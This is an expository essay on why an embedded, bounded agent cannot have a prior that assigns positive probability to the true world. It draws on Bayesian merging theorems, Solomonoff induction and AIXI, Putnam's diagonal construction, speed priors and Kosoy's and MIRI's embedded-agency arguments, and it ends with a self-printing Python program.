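# Why a Bounded Agent Inside the World Cannot Have a Prior That Contains the True World

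## What it means for a prior to contain the true world

Realizability is the assumption in Bayesian learning theory that the learner's prior gives a probability above zero to the world the learner is actually in. With enough evidence, a learner that meets this assumption will forecast about as well as if it had known the truth from the start. Most proofs that learning works rely on realizability.

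Several AI safety researchers have argued that no reasoner made of physical parts can have a prior that contains the true world, because that world contains the reasoner itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, sets out the argument. Vanessa Kosoy starts from a similar argument in developing infra-Bayesianism, an alternative to Bayesian learning theory. The world may also contain copies of the reasoner, stronger reasoners, or people about as complicated as it is, and the argument differs for each.

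### An agent and its hypotheses

In the usual setting, an agent repeatedly takes an action and then receives an observation, often with a numerical reward. The environment is everything that determines what the agent observes, given its actions. The agent does not know which environment it faces. It starts with a hypothesis class, the set of environments it considers possible, and a prior, which gives each of them a probability before the agent sees any evidence.

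Suppose a machine prints a 0 or a 1 every second, and an agent earns a point whenever it guesses the next digit correctly. The agent considers three hypotheses: the machine tosses a fair coin (prior 1/2), prints only 1s (prior 1/4), or alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 (prior 1/4). The first two digits are 1 and 1. The probability of that pair is 1/4 under the coin hypothesis, 1 under the constant one and 0 under the alternating one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching probability, which gives 1/8, 1/4 and 0, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The agent now gives the coin 1/3 and the constant machine 2/3. Its probability that the third digit is a 1 is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6, so it guesses 1. The agent acts on this weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts, which statisticians call the mixture.

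Now suppose the machine really repeats 1, 1, 0. The third digit rules out the constant machine, and the alternating one has already been ruled out. Only the coin remains, so the agent will give every later digit a probability of 1/2, however many times the pattern repeats. Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes such a hypothesis as refuted from the beginning.

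A prior is realizable if it assigns the true environment a probability above zero, and non-realizable otherwise. Game theorists, whose environments include the other players' strategies, say that a realizable prior has a grain of truth. The agent above has a non-realizable prior, because the true environment is not one of the three in its hypothesis class.

Absolute continuity is weaker than realizability and easy to confuse with it. It requires only that every event with positive probability under the true environment μ also has positive probability under the mixture ξ. Realizability implies a stronger property, which Leike calls dominance. If μ has prior weight w > 0, then ξ(x) is at least w·μ(x) for every finite sequence x, because μ contributes w·μ(x) to the mixture.

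Leike illustrates the gap with an agent that is certain a coin is fair. The coin actually lands heads with probability 2/3 until its first tails and is fair from then on, so the true world is not in the agent's class. On an unbroken run of t heads, the ratio of the agent's probability to the true one is (3/4)^t, which eventually falls below any fixed w > 0, so dominance fails. But with probability 1 the coin eventually lands tails, and after that the agent's predictions are exactly right. A prior can therefore leave out the true world and still do everything we would ask of it, so it matters which condition an impossibility argument rules out.

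### Two guarantees

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the merging-of-opinions theorem in 1962. Suppose an imaginary observer knows μ and sees the same evidence as the agent. If μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, then with probability 1 the largest gap between the agent's probabilities and the observer's, over all events, shrinks to zero. These events include claims about the entire infinite future, such as the claim that every raven the agent will ever see is black. Realizability implies absolute continuity, so the result holds for any agent with a realizable prior. Absolute continuity is also close to necessary. Leike cites a converse by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, under which μ must be absolutely continuous with respect to ξ if the agent's probabilities merge with the observer's in this sense and the agent gives positive probability to every finite sequence the world could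 produce.

Some weaker kinds of learning don't require the prior to give the truth positive probability. For example, an agent who considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely will forecast by Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (h+1)/(n+2) after h heads in n flips. This prior gives positive probability to ranges of biases but not to any single bias. If the coin's true bias is 0.7, the forecast for the next flip still converges to 0.7, which Leike classes as weak merging. But the agent will always give probability 0 to the true statement that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.7, though this doesn't matter for most purposes.

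Both kinds of merging apply only to what happens under the agent's actual behavior, so an agent that never opens a door may never learn what is behind it.

A further guarantee holds whatever kind of world produced the sequence of outcomes. Under log loss, a forecaster that gave probability p to what happened loses −log₂ p bits, which is 0 bits when p is 1, 1 bit when p is 1/2, and 10 bits when p is 1/1024. Its total loss over a sequence is −log₂ of the probability it gave the whole sequence. If a hypothesis h has prior weight w, the mixture gives the sequence at least w times the probability that h gives it, so the mixture's total loss exceeds h's by at most −log₂ w bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the same short proof.

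Suppose the hypothesis "only 1s" has a prior weight of 1/1024, the fair coin has the remaining 1023/1024, and the machine prints only 1s. The hypothesis "only 1s" then has zero log loss. After ten digits, the mixture's total loss is about 9.0 bits, and it gives "only 1s" a probability of about one half. After twenty digits, its loss is 9.999 bits, and it gives "only 1s" a probability of 99.9%. The mixture's total loss never reaches ten bits, however long the machine runs, while someone certain of the fair coin loses one bit on every digit. On any sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/1024 by at most ten bits, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

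Demski and Garrabrant take from this a way of reading the prior in which truth hardly matters. The hypotheses are experts, the prior is the agent's initial trust in each, and Bayes' rule moves trust towards whichever experts forecast better. On this reading, an agent whose hypotheses are all computer programs assumes only that the experts it competes with are programs, not that the world is one. Kosoy reads the same mathematics as a belief about the world. She argued on the podcast AXRP that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", held with probability one, and that trouble is unsurprising when that belief is false. The expert reading is fair if one wants only forecasts with low log loss relative to the experts. Such forecasts can still be poor, as in the 1, 1, 0 example, where the agent ends up matching its best expert, which is a coin.

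Demski and Garrabrant list other things that can go wrong: the posterior can oscillate for ever, probabilities can be badly calibrated, and estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure can all be poor. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a 2025 introduction to Kosoy's programme, illustrates most of these failures with a coin that gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, each run twice as long as the last. The agent forecasts by Laplace's rule. Its probability of heads is exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads, just before a longer run of tails, and close to 1/3 at the end of a run of tails, just before a longer run of heads. After 31 flips come 32 tails, and the agent favours heads for the first 11 of them. Then come 64 heads, and it favours tails for the first 21. Each period of error is about twice as long as the last.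 The agent's posterior over the coin's bias becomes more concentrated as the flips accumulate, but its centre keeps moving between about 2/3 and about 1/3. Over the first 31 flips the agent's log loss is 30.4 bits, compared with 31 for blind guessing and none for a forecaster who knew the rule. The log-loss bound still holds, because the agent does nearly as well as the best fixed bias, but every fixed bias describes this coin badly.

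A prior that leaves out the true world does not always cause this much trouble. If the coin alternates heads and tails, the forecast is still wrong, but it settles at 1/2. Kosoy acknowledges that one can sometimes prove guarantees without realizability if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable statistical pattern. She thinks this assumption is too strong for realistic cases.

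### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

An obvious response to the doubling coin is a larger hypothesis class. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed one that includes everything a computer program could generate. Suppose we feed a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, a program written by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence is the probability that the machine's output begins with that sequence. Each n-bit program has probability 2 to the power −n, so shorter programs count for more. A ten-bit program has weight 1/1024, so the ten-bit bound above applies to it. A thousand-bit program can predict better than the mixture by at most a thousand bits in total. The doubling coin follows a rule that takes a few lines to write, so an agent with this prior would soon learn it.

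The program lengths depend on which universal computer one picks, but switching computers changes each length by at most a fixed amount. A more serious problem is that no program can compute the prior. This difficulty stems from Hilary Putnam's 1963 theorem that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's design for an agent that plans with this prior. At each step it treats as a possible environment every program that takes the agent's actions as input and would have printed exactly the observations and rewards received so far. It gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. AIXI then looks ahead to a fixed horizon and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaging over what the environment might send back and assuming that it will choose the best action at each later step. It repeats this process after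 the next observation. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXI as sequential decision theory with a universal prior in place of the unknown true one. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls AIXI the first complete theory of AI and adds that it needs approximating in practice.

The results on AIXI's actions are weaker than those on its forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant mention two, both of which assume realizability. If the environment is itself a random draw from the Solomonoff prior, AIXI earns the highest expected reward, which is almost how AIXI is defined. A variant that acts at each stage as if one hypothesis sampled from its posterior were true becomes optimal in the long run in any environment that a program with access to random bits could simulate. Leike proves that even when realizability holds, an unlucky choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave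 drastically.

Description length and computational complexity are different measures. Description length is the length of the shortest program that produces something, however long the program takes to run. Computational complexity is the time and memory needed to compute what a hypothesis predicts. A program that plays out every possible game of chess and then prints 1 if White can force a win can be written in about a page, but no computer will ever finish running it. A table of a million random digits has a very long description, but reading it out takes very little computation. The Solomonoff prior penalizes hypotheses only for their description length, regardless of how much computation they require.

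A prior can penalize a program for both its length and its running time. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, in the version Leike analyses, divides each program's weight by the number of steps it runs. If a ten-bit program needs t² steps to print t digits, the cap on its possible lead over the mixture rises from 10 bits to 10 + 2 log₂ t. That is about 30 bits after a thousand digits and 50 after a million, which is still tiny. If the program needs 2 to the power t steps, the cap is 10 + t bits, which is worthless because a forecaster who says 1/2 every time loses only t bits. An agent that penalizes running time therefore keeps a useful guarantee against fast hypotheses but loses it against very slow ones, however short they are. So the complaint that the world is too complex for an agent means little until we know whether "complex" refers to program length or running time.

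### Agents inside their environment

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain what changes when an agent is physical. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She is smaller than the environment and made of the same kind of parts, and her decisions are facts about it too.

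Unlimited computing power does not guarantee realizability, and AIXI is an example. Like Alexei, AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. A program can compute each of AIXI's hypotheses, or at least approximate it from below, but no program can do either for AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is therefore outside the first one's hypothesis class. The problem also arises with a single agent. Wyeth and Hutter consider an agent that applies the universal prior to its own actions and observations together, as one long sequence, and they note that the process generating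 this sequence is not in the hypothesis class either.

Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI explains rational belief using an agent much bigger than its world, and that Emmy's problem differs in kind from Alexei's. They are not complaining that nobody can run AIXI, and they compare themselves to a theorist whose abstract model a programmer rejects as too slow.

Their argument against realizability for Emmy goes roughly like this:

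1. A Bayesian agent holds each environment it considers possible in full detail, and knows everything that each of them implies.
2. An embedded agent is part of its environment, so an exact model of the environment includes an exact model of the agent.
3. An exact model of the agent would be as big as the agent, with nothing left over for the rest of the world.
4. So the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses.
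5. Every known guarantee stronger than bounded log loss assumes that it is, and an embedded agent has no claim to those guarantees.

MIRI's original 2018 post, *Embedded World-Models*, summarizes the middle of this argument as "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Premise 3 is about storage, and a description can be far smaller than the thing it describes. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge this. A small agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 1, which is a claim about what it takes to count as a Bayesian.

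Kosoy's programme runs the argument on running cost instead:

1. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each of them must cost less to compute than the agent does.
2. The environment costs at least as much to compute as the agent, because it includes the agent's own hardware, or other agents that model it, or simply the rest of the physical world.
3. So no hypothesis in the prior describes the environment exactly.
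4. The truth has prior probability zero, and the merging theorem does not apply.

The 2025 introduction calls the obstacle irreflexivity, meaning that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis that is more computationally complex than the agent itself. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy gives a second reason that does not depend on computational complexity. Nobody can give an agent a reliable forecast of its own action, because the agent might respond by doing the opposite.

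### Unlikely, unaffordable or contradictory

These arguments support three different claims about realizability, and the literature slides between them.

The mildest claim is that realizability is unlikely. No agent can give positive weight to every conceivable environment, so the designer has to leave most of them out, and the real one is probably among those left out. Sterkenburg argues more generally that every learning method rests on restrictive assumptions. This argument is persuasive, but it applies to Alexei as much as to Emmy. In the doubling coin example, the agent failed because its class was too narrow, and a slightly wider class would have fixed the problem.

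A stronger claim is that realizability requires more computing resources than the agent has. A true hypothesis exists, and an agent could have it without contradiction, but this agent cannot store or run it. A bigger computer would help if the world stayed the same size, but an embedded agent's computer is part of the world it has to describe, so enlarging the computer also enlarges the world.

In the comments under the 2025 introduction, a reader questioned whether hypotheses that need a lot of computation to run really stop an agent from learning. Suppose an unknown function is one of two functions on networks of points and links. The first gives the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another, and the second gives the size of the largest group with no links at all. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either for large networks, but an agent can tell which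 function it has by asking for the value on a network of n points that are all linked to one another. The answer is n for the first function and 1 for the second. The respondent accepted the example but called it "mostly immaterial", because it is extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the real universe.

That may well be right, but it weakens the claim from "cannot" to "very probably will not". A better answer is that the learner in the example knows which function it faces but still cannot work out the function's value on an awkward network. The guarantees are about forecasts, and the learner cannot forecast from the truth it has identified.

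The strongest claim is that realizability is contradictory, so that no amount of computing power would help. Demski and Garrabrant write that the assumption may be unrealistic in machine learning but is usually consistent there, whereas in games it may be inconsistent. Two players of rock-paper-scissors cannot both predict each other better than chance and play to win, since each would then have to beat the other more often than not. In another of their examples, a map of an unfinished road cannot be accurate because the builders will see it and deliberately build something different. Both contradictions require something in the world to respond to the forecast, so they are no reason to think that an agent must be wrong about a world that does not react to its beliefs. Even in games, the contradiction can sometimes be avoided. If both players choose each move with probability one third, each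 can know the other's strategy exactly and gain nothing from it. Reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that randomize wherever a fixed answer would be contradictory, extend this solution to agents that reason about one another.

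## A sequence built to contradict the agent's predictions

Rock-paper-scissors players and the builders of the unfinished road defeat a forecast by responding to it. A computer program can do the same to any forecaster whose own method is a program. Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963 while criticizing the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down a formal logic of inductive reasoning. As Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument, Putnam required that such a logic eventually detect every pattern a program could generate, and that a program be able to carry it out. He showed that no method meets both conditions.

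### Putnam's construction

A predictor takes the digits so far and returns a probability that the next digit is 1. Take any computable predictor and generate a sequence as follows:

1. Run the predictor on the digits so far, starting with none.
2. If it gives 1 a probability of 1/2 or less, write a 1. Otherwise write a 0.
3. Go back to step 1.

These steps form a program, so the sequence is computable. The predictor never assigns a probability above 1/2 to the digit that comes next, so it loses at least one bit per digit and does no better than a predictor that always answers 1/2. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds an object to differ from a given predictor at every step, or from every member of a list.

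Laplace's rule of succession, with its forecast of (h+1)/(n+2), makes an easy victim:

| Digits so far | Rule's probability of 1 | Next digit | Rule's probability of that digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

Whenever the sequence has equal numbers of ones and zeros, the rule gives a 1 probability 1/2, and the next digit is 1. That extra 1 raises the probability above 1/2, so the next digit is 0. The sequence is therefore 101010 and so on. The six probabilities in the last column multiply to 1/140, so the rule's log loss on the first six digits is log₂ 140, or about 7.1 bits, compared with 6 bits for assigning 1/2 to every digit. After a hundred digits the rule's loss is 103 bits, while a program that predicts the alternating digits with certainty has a loss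 of zero.

By the log-loss bound, a mixture that gave the sequence any prior weight above zero would have a cap on its total loss. The predictor's loss grows without limit, so the weight must be zero, and every computable prior leaves out at least one computable world. Conditions weaker than realizability also fail. Absolute continuity fails because the event "exactly this sequence" has probability 1 in the true world and 0 under the prior. Weak merging fails because the probability the predictor gives to the correct next digit would have to approach 1, and it never exceeds 1/2. Leike's agent with the wrong belief about a coin could do without realizability, but a predictor facing its own contradicting sequence does not meet even these weaker conditions.

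Step 2 has a small gap. A program may be able to compute the predictor's probabilities only to any chosen accuracy, and if the true value is exactly 1/2, no finite accuracy will settle which side of 1/2 it lies on. Schubert (2024), in *Predictability and Randomness*, a report that dates from 1977, closes the gap by allowing some slack. At each step, the program accepts whichever digit it first confirms to have a probability below a threshold slightly above 1/2, and the threshold moves closer to 1/2 with each step. One of the two digits must eventually pass, because they cannot both have a probability above 1/2. The slack lowers the predictor's loss by at most 1 bit on the first digit, 1/2 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, so the total loss after n digits is still more than n − 2 bits.

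By Putnam's theorem, every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence. The sequence depends on the predictor, and every computable sequence can be learned by some other predictor. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives a simple example. If a predictor always assigns probability 1/2, its contradicting sequence is a single digit repeated forever. A second predictor could be certain of that sequence from the start, but it would have a contradicting sequence of its own.

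The theorem also limits what a prior can do when it is read as a panel of experts. Suppose the experts are all the computable predictors. The alternating program is one of them, and Laplace's rule falls behind it by about a bit per digit. Every computable forecaster falls behind some computable expert in this way, so none can stay within a fixed number of bits of them all. A weighted average of all the experts would stay that close, but Sterkenburg points out that this average is not computable, so no one could use it.

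### How complex the contradicting sequence has to be

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018; first appeared in 2006) shows that a world barely more complex than a predictor can contradict it, so the theorem is not limited to very elaborate worlds. Legg measures complexity by description length and considers predictors that name a digit instead of giving probabilities. Such a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it. The program that contradicts a predictor consists of the predictor and a fixed instruction to reverse its answer, so its description is longer than the predictor's by at most a constant. The predictor is wrong about every digit, so it never learns the sequence.

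A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences, but it cannot learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random digits and then consists only of zeros. Suppose a predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. It does not learn its contradicting sequence, so that sequence must have complexity above n. But that sequence is at most a constant more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity must be at least about n.

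Legg also shows that this bound is nearly exact, by building a predictor of complexity only slightly above n that learns all of these sequences. Of the programs of length n or less, some number h generate endless sequences. No procedure can calculate h for every n, but for any particular n it is a fixed number that a predictor could carry in its code. For n = 1000, writing down h takes about 1,021 bits. To predict the next digit after k digits, the predictor runs all the programs side by side until h of them have produced k + 1 digits. It then copies a program whose first k digits match the ones observed. The programs that eventually stop producing output drop out as k grows, so after some point only the h endless programs remain and the predictor makes no more errors.

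So a powerful computable predictor has to be long. The Solomonoff prior has a short definition, but no program can compute it. Legg adds that any consistent formal system has a limit, which he puts at around n = 1000, beyond which it cannot prove that any specific predictor learns all sequences up to complexity n, even though such predictors exist.

### Limits on time and memory

Legg gave the predictors unlimited time and memory, which no physical agent has. The argument also holds for predictors with limited time and memory, because reversing a digit takes almost no computation. If a predictor needs t steps for each digit, a program can contradict it using only slightly more than t steps per digit, and the same holds for memory. So even an agent with very limited resources can be contradicted by sequences that take about as much computation to generate as the agent uses.

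*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) applies this to the speed prior, in the version that Leike analyses. It proves that a predictor using this prior makes only logarithmically many errors on any sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the length). If a program could compute the prior, or a close approximation to it, in polynomial time, a program could also generate the contradicting sequence in polynomial time. The predictor would then make only logarithmically many errors on that sequence, but by construction it makes an error at every digit. So no program can compute the speed prior in polynomial time. The paper's best method takes doubly exponential time.

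Their results are less discouraging for an agent in an easy world. If a program can generate the actual sequence in polynomial time, another program can compute Schmidhuber's original speed prior along that sequence in polynomial time. The agent needs exponential time only on harder sequences. But it cannot know the power of the polynomial in advance, so it cannot guarantee that it will stay within any particular time limit. They also describe an earlier method by Vladimir Vovk that fixes the time limit at the outset. It runs in polynomial time and predicts every source that meets the chosen limits, but it has no guarantee for a source that needs a larger power.

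The most direct way to build a bounded prior follows the same pattern. It mixes all programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per digit. There are about 2^l such programs, so running each for t steps takes about 2^l × t steps per digit. If t steps take a millisecond, a mixture of all programs of up to 20 bits takes about 17 minutes per digit. With programs of up to 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, it takes 4 × 10^19 years per digit.

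The mixture is therefore far outside its own class. The program that contradicts it is short, since it needs only the numbers l and t and some fixed instructions, but it takes about 2^l × t steps per digit and so breaks the time limit. No faster implementation could bring the mixture inside the class. If the mixture could be computed in just under t steps, the contradicting program would satisfy both limits (for any l large enough to hold the instructions). The mixture would then give that program positive weight, and the log-loss bound would cap the mixture's total loss on the program's sequence, but the construction makes that loss grow without limit.

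The factor 2^l comes from running the programs one by one, and some mixtures need much less computation. Laplace's rule, for example, averages over infinitely many possible biases of a coin by counting ones and zeros. The rule is still outside its own class, as the alternating sequence shows. So when a mixture takes less computation, its contradicting sequence also takes less computation to generate.

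AIXItl, the bounded version of AIXI in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, needs more computation than the programs it competes with, as the mixture does in forecasting. Each candidate program proposes an action and states how much reward it expects. Before it starts, AIXItl checks every possible proof up to a certain length and keeps only the programs of length at most l that provably never overstate their reward. In each cycle it runs each of these programs for t steps and takes the action with the highest stated reward. By this measure it does at least as well as any program that fits the limits and has a short enough proof. Its own code is short, but each cycle takes about 2^l × t steps, and Hutter calls the factor 2^l unreasonably large. He doubts that any agent can take at most t steps and match every other agent that does so, for the same reason that no universal predictor exists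 within a time limit.

Kosoy's argument from computing requirements assumes that each of an agent's hypotheses must take less computation than the agent. Putnam's construction proves a similar but weaker claim, that an agent cannot cover every world that takes as much computation as the agent does. It can still cover some of them, just as the rule "always say 0" covers some sequences far more complex than the rule.

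### Solomonoff and Levin's escape

The Solomonoff prior belongs to its own class. Leonid Levin worked out the rigorous version around 1970 by making the class larger.

Sterkenburg explains it first with functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list every function that some program computes for all inputs, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 is also computable for all inputs, but it differs from the nth function at input n, so it is not on the list. No program can therefore produce such a list. But a program can list all programs, including those that never finish on some inputs. The diagonal function built from this second list does appear on it, say in place k. This is not a contradiction, because program k never finishes on input k and so has no output there to add 1 to.

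The counterpart for prediction is to allow probabilities that a program can only approach from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value and never fall. Such probabilities are called semicomputable. The class must also include processes that may stop partway, so the probabilities of a sequence's two continuations may add up to less than the probability of the sequence, but not more. A program can list all such assignments. Schubert proves this by taking every program that produces rising estimates and capping any estimate that would break the rule about continuations. The mixture gives the first assignment on the list a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. A weighted sum of rising estimates also rises, so a program can approach the mixture from below, and the mixture is itself on the list. It therefore gives positive weight to every member of its class, including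 itself.

The problem appears when we use the mixture to predict. The forecast for the next digit is the probability of the longer sequence divided by the probability of the shorter one. As the estimates of these two probabilities rise, their ratio can go up or down. Suppose the current estimates are 0.1 for the longer sequence and 0.2 for the shorter one, which gives a forecast of 1/2. If the second estimate rises to 0.4, the forecast drops to 1/4, and if the first then rises to 0.3, the forecast jumps to 3/4. A program can never tell whether the forecast has settled.

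These forecasts are limit-computable, but Sterkenburg proves that no method can approach them from below. If one could, a program could write 1s until the method's estimate of the probability of another 1 passed 1/2. This would eventually happen, because the mixture would learn the sequence if the 1s continued forever. The program would then write a 0 and repeat the process forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, and the mixture would give more than 1/2 to the wrong digit infinitely often. This is impossible, because the mixture learns every computable sequence.

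Anyone who wants a forecast today has to stop the calculation. If a program decides when to stop, the procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's theorem applies to it. If no program can make that decision, we could not build the procedure. A mixture of all limit-computable predictors does not help, because Putnam's construction also works for machines that can tell which programs finish, and at every level above that. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal method of prediction, and finds it hard to see semicomputable assignments as a natural description of the methods available to us. That seems right for an embedded agent, which needs its forecasts by some deadline. The escape shows that a class can contain its own mixture, but no physical agent could use that mixture.

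### Neth's dilemma

One reply is that an agent can approximate the Solomonoff prior, for example by cutting off the search for programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that relying on approximation undermines the defence against another objection, that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal computer. Defenders of the prior answer that this choice stops mattering as evidence accumulates, because any two Solomonoff priors give probability zero to the same events, so by the merging theorem their forecasts almost surely converge.

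A computable approximation must give probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may differ on which sequences those are. If they do, absolute continuity fails between them and the merging theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that at least one of the two must then give positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards complete disagreement. So a defender of the Solomonoff prior can claim that the choice of computer stops mattering as evidence accumulates, or that an agent can use the prior in approximate form, but not both. Accepting only approximations that give probability zero to the same events would avoid this disagreement, but they would then all rule out some computable sequence in advance, which the Solomonoff prior was supposed to avoid.

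Neth considers the objection that the agent's real prior is the Solomonoff prior and the computable approximation is only a tool for estimating it, as a pocket calculator gives a rounded value of π. Neth replies that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear what it would mean for the agent to have the Solomonoff prior. This reply depends on what makes it true that an agent has a given prior, which Neth leaves open. It is persuasive for a machine whose forecasts always come from the computable version, because the machine would behave the same whichever of the two priors it had.

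Sterkenburg also criticizes the advice to approximate the Solomonoff prior. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it for some choice of universal computer and cut-offs, so the advice rules out no computable predictor until someone specifies which approximations are better than others.

### Forecasts that depend on a private coin

Calibration remains possible on every sequence, though an agent can lose it when its prior leaves out the truth. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies. For example, a 1 should turn up on about 70% of the occasions when the forecaster gave a 1 a 70% chance.

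David Oakes showed in 1985 that every fixed forecasting rule is badly calibrated on some sequence, and Philip Dawid connected the result to Putnam's argument in the same year. Suppose a forecaster uses Laplace's rule to predict the probability of a 1, rounded to the nearest 10%, and a program picks each bit to contradict the rounded forecast. Apart from a single forecast of 70% near the start, the forecaster only says 50% or 60%. A 1 follows every forecast of 50%, and a 0 follows every forecast of 60%.

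Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this by randomizing. In the example, suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 50% and 60%, and the program must fix each digit without access to the result. The program can no longer make the ones follow one forecast and the zeros follow the other. Over time a 1 will be about equally common after both forecasts, so if ones make up 55% of the digits, each forecast is off by only 5 points. Foster and Vohra's method sets the odds of the toss based on past errors. On any sequence, it brings the long-run calibration error as close to zero as one likes, with high probability, even if whoever picks the digits knows the method and all the earlier forecasts.

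A forecaster can be calibrated without predicting well. On the sequence 101010, one who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but misses the pattern. Randomizing does not ensure accuracy either. Legg notes that a program can simulate a randomizing predictor, estimate how often it would name each digit, and write the less likely one, so that the predictor is right no more than about half the time. The program must also be unable to compute the forecaster's random numbers. If they come from an ordinary computer routine, the forecaster is following a fixed rule and Oakes's result applies again.

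### Whether the actual world would behave this way

Putnam's theorem shows that for each computable agent there is a world that contradicts its predictions. It gives no reason to think that the agent lives in that world. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature is not, as far as he knew, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". His remark is a fair caution against assuming that the true world is computable, but an uncomputable world need not contradict the agent's predictions.

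A program that runs in about a second can contradict the predictions of an agent that has to answer within a second. Legg showed that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, once n is large enough. Any sequence that only complex predictors can learn is therefore practically impossible to compute. But Legg's short predictor runs every program of length up to n for 2^(n+1) steps. After fifty digits it needs about 5 × 10^30 steps to predict the next one, far more than the agent can run in a second.

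Such a world is still unlikely to arise by accident. If the digits come from a fair coin that has nothing to do with the agent, the chance that the first hundred all contradict its forecasts is one in 2^100, or about one in 10^30. For the contradiction to persist, something in the world has to depend on the agent's forecasts. This is easy to arrange when the agent is embedded in the world. For example, a lamp could be wired to light exactly when the agent announces a probability of 1/2 or less that it will light. The wiring doesn't have to reproduce the agent's computation, since it only responds to the announcement.

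The lamp is less of a problem for realizability than it looks, because the announcement is one of the agent's actions. "The lamp lights if I announce 1/2 or less" is a very short hypothesis, and a prior over programs that take the agent's actions as input will contain it. An agent with such a prior has the true world in its prior and can learn the rule exactly, but it still cannot announce an accurate forecast. If it minimizes its log loss, it will announce 1/2 every time, even though it knows the lamp will light, and lose one bit each time.

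Now suppose that the lamp ignores the announcement and is controlled by a second computer, which runs the agent's program on the same observations and lights the lamp whenever the result is 1/2 or less. The agent's actions don't affect the lamp, so the agent faces a fixed sequence that takes slightly more computation to produce than the agent's predictions. Putnam's theorem covers this case, which requires the world to contain a second process that carries out the agent's calculation.

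## The agent's own hardware and program

An embedded agent's world always contains at least one process that carries out the agent's calculation, which is the agent's own hardware running its program. MIRI's argument that an agent can't fit a model of itself "in every detail" inside its own head starts from this fact. People usually picture the problem as an endless regress, in which a full model of the world includes the agent, the agent includes the model, and that model includes another model of the agent.

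The preprint *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) uses the regress to argue that nobody can simulate a universe from inside it. The simulated universe would contain a simulated computer running another simulation, and so on, and the outermost computer would have to supply the resources for all the simulations. The preprint concludes that neither more powerful computers nor quantum computers would help.

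The conclusion does not follow, and a very short program shows why.

### A program that prints itself

Here is a complete program in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

It works like this:

1. The first line stores a text under the name s. The text is a template for the whole program, with a gap, marked %r, where the template itself belongs. (The \n stands for a line break and the %% for a single percent sign.)
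2. The second line takes the template, fills the gap with a copy of the template in quotation marks, and prints the result.
3. The printout therefore begins with "s = ", goes on with the quoted template, and ends with the instruction to print. Those are the two lines of the program, character for character.

The program is 40 characters long, and its template is only 20. The program uses the template both as a pattern to fill in and as plain text to copy. The regress stops because the program can copy the text without working out what the text describes, so it doesn't need to store a second copy of itself.

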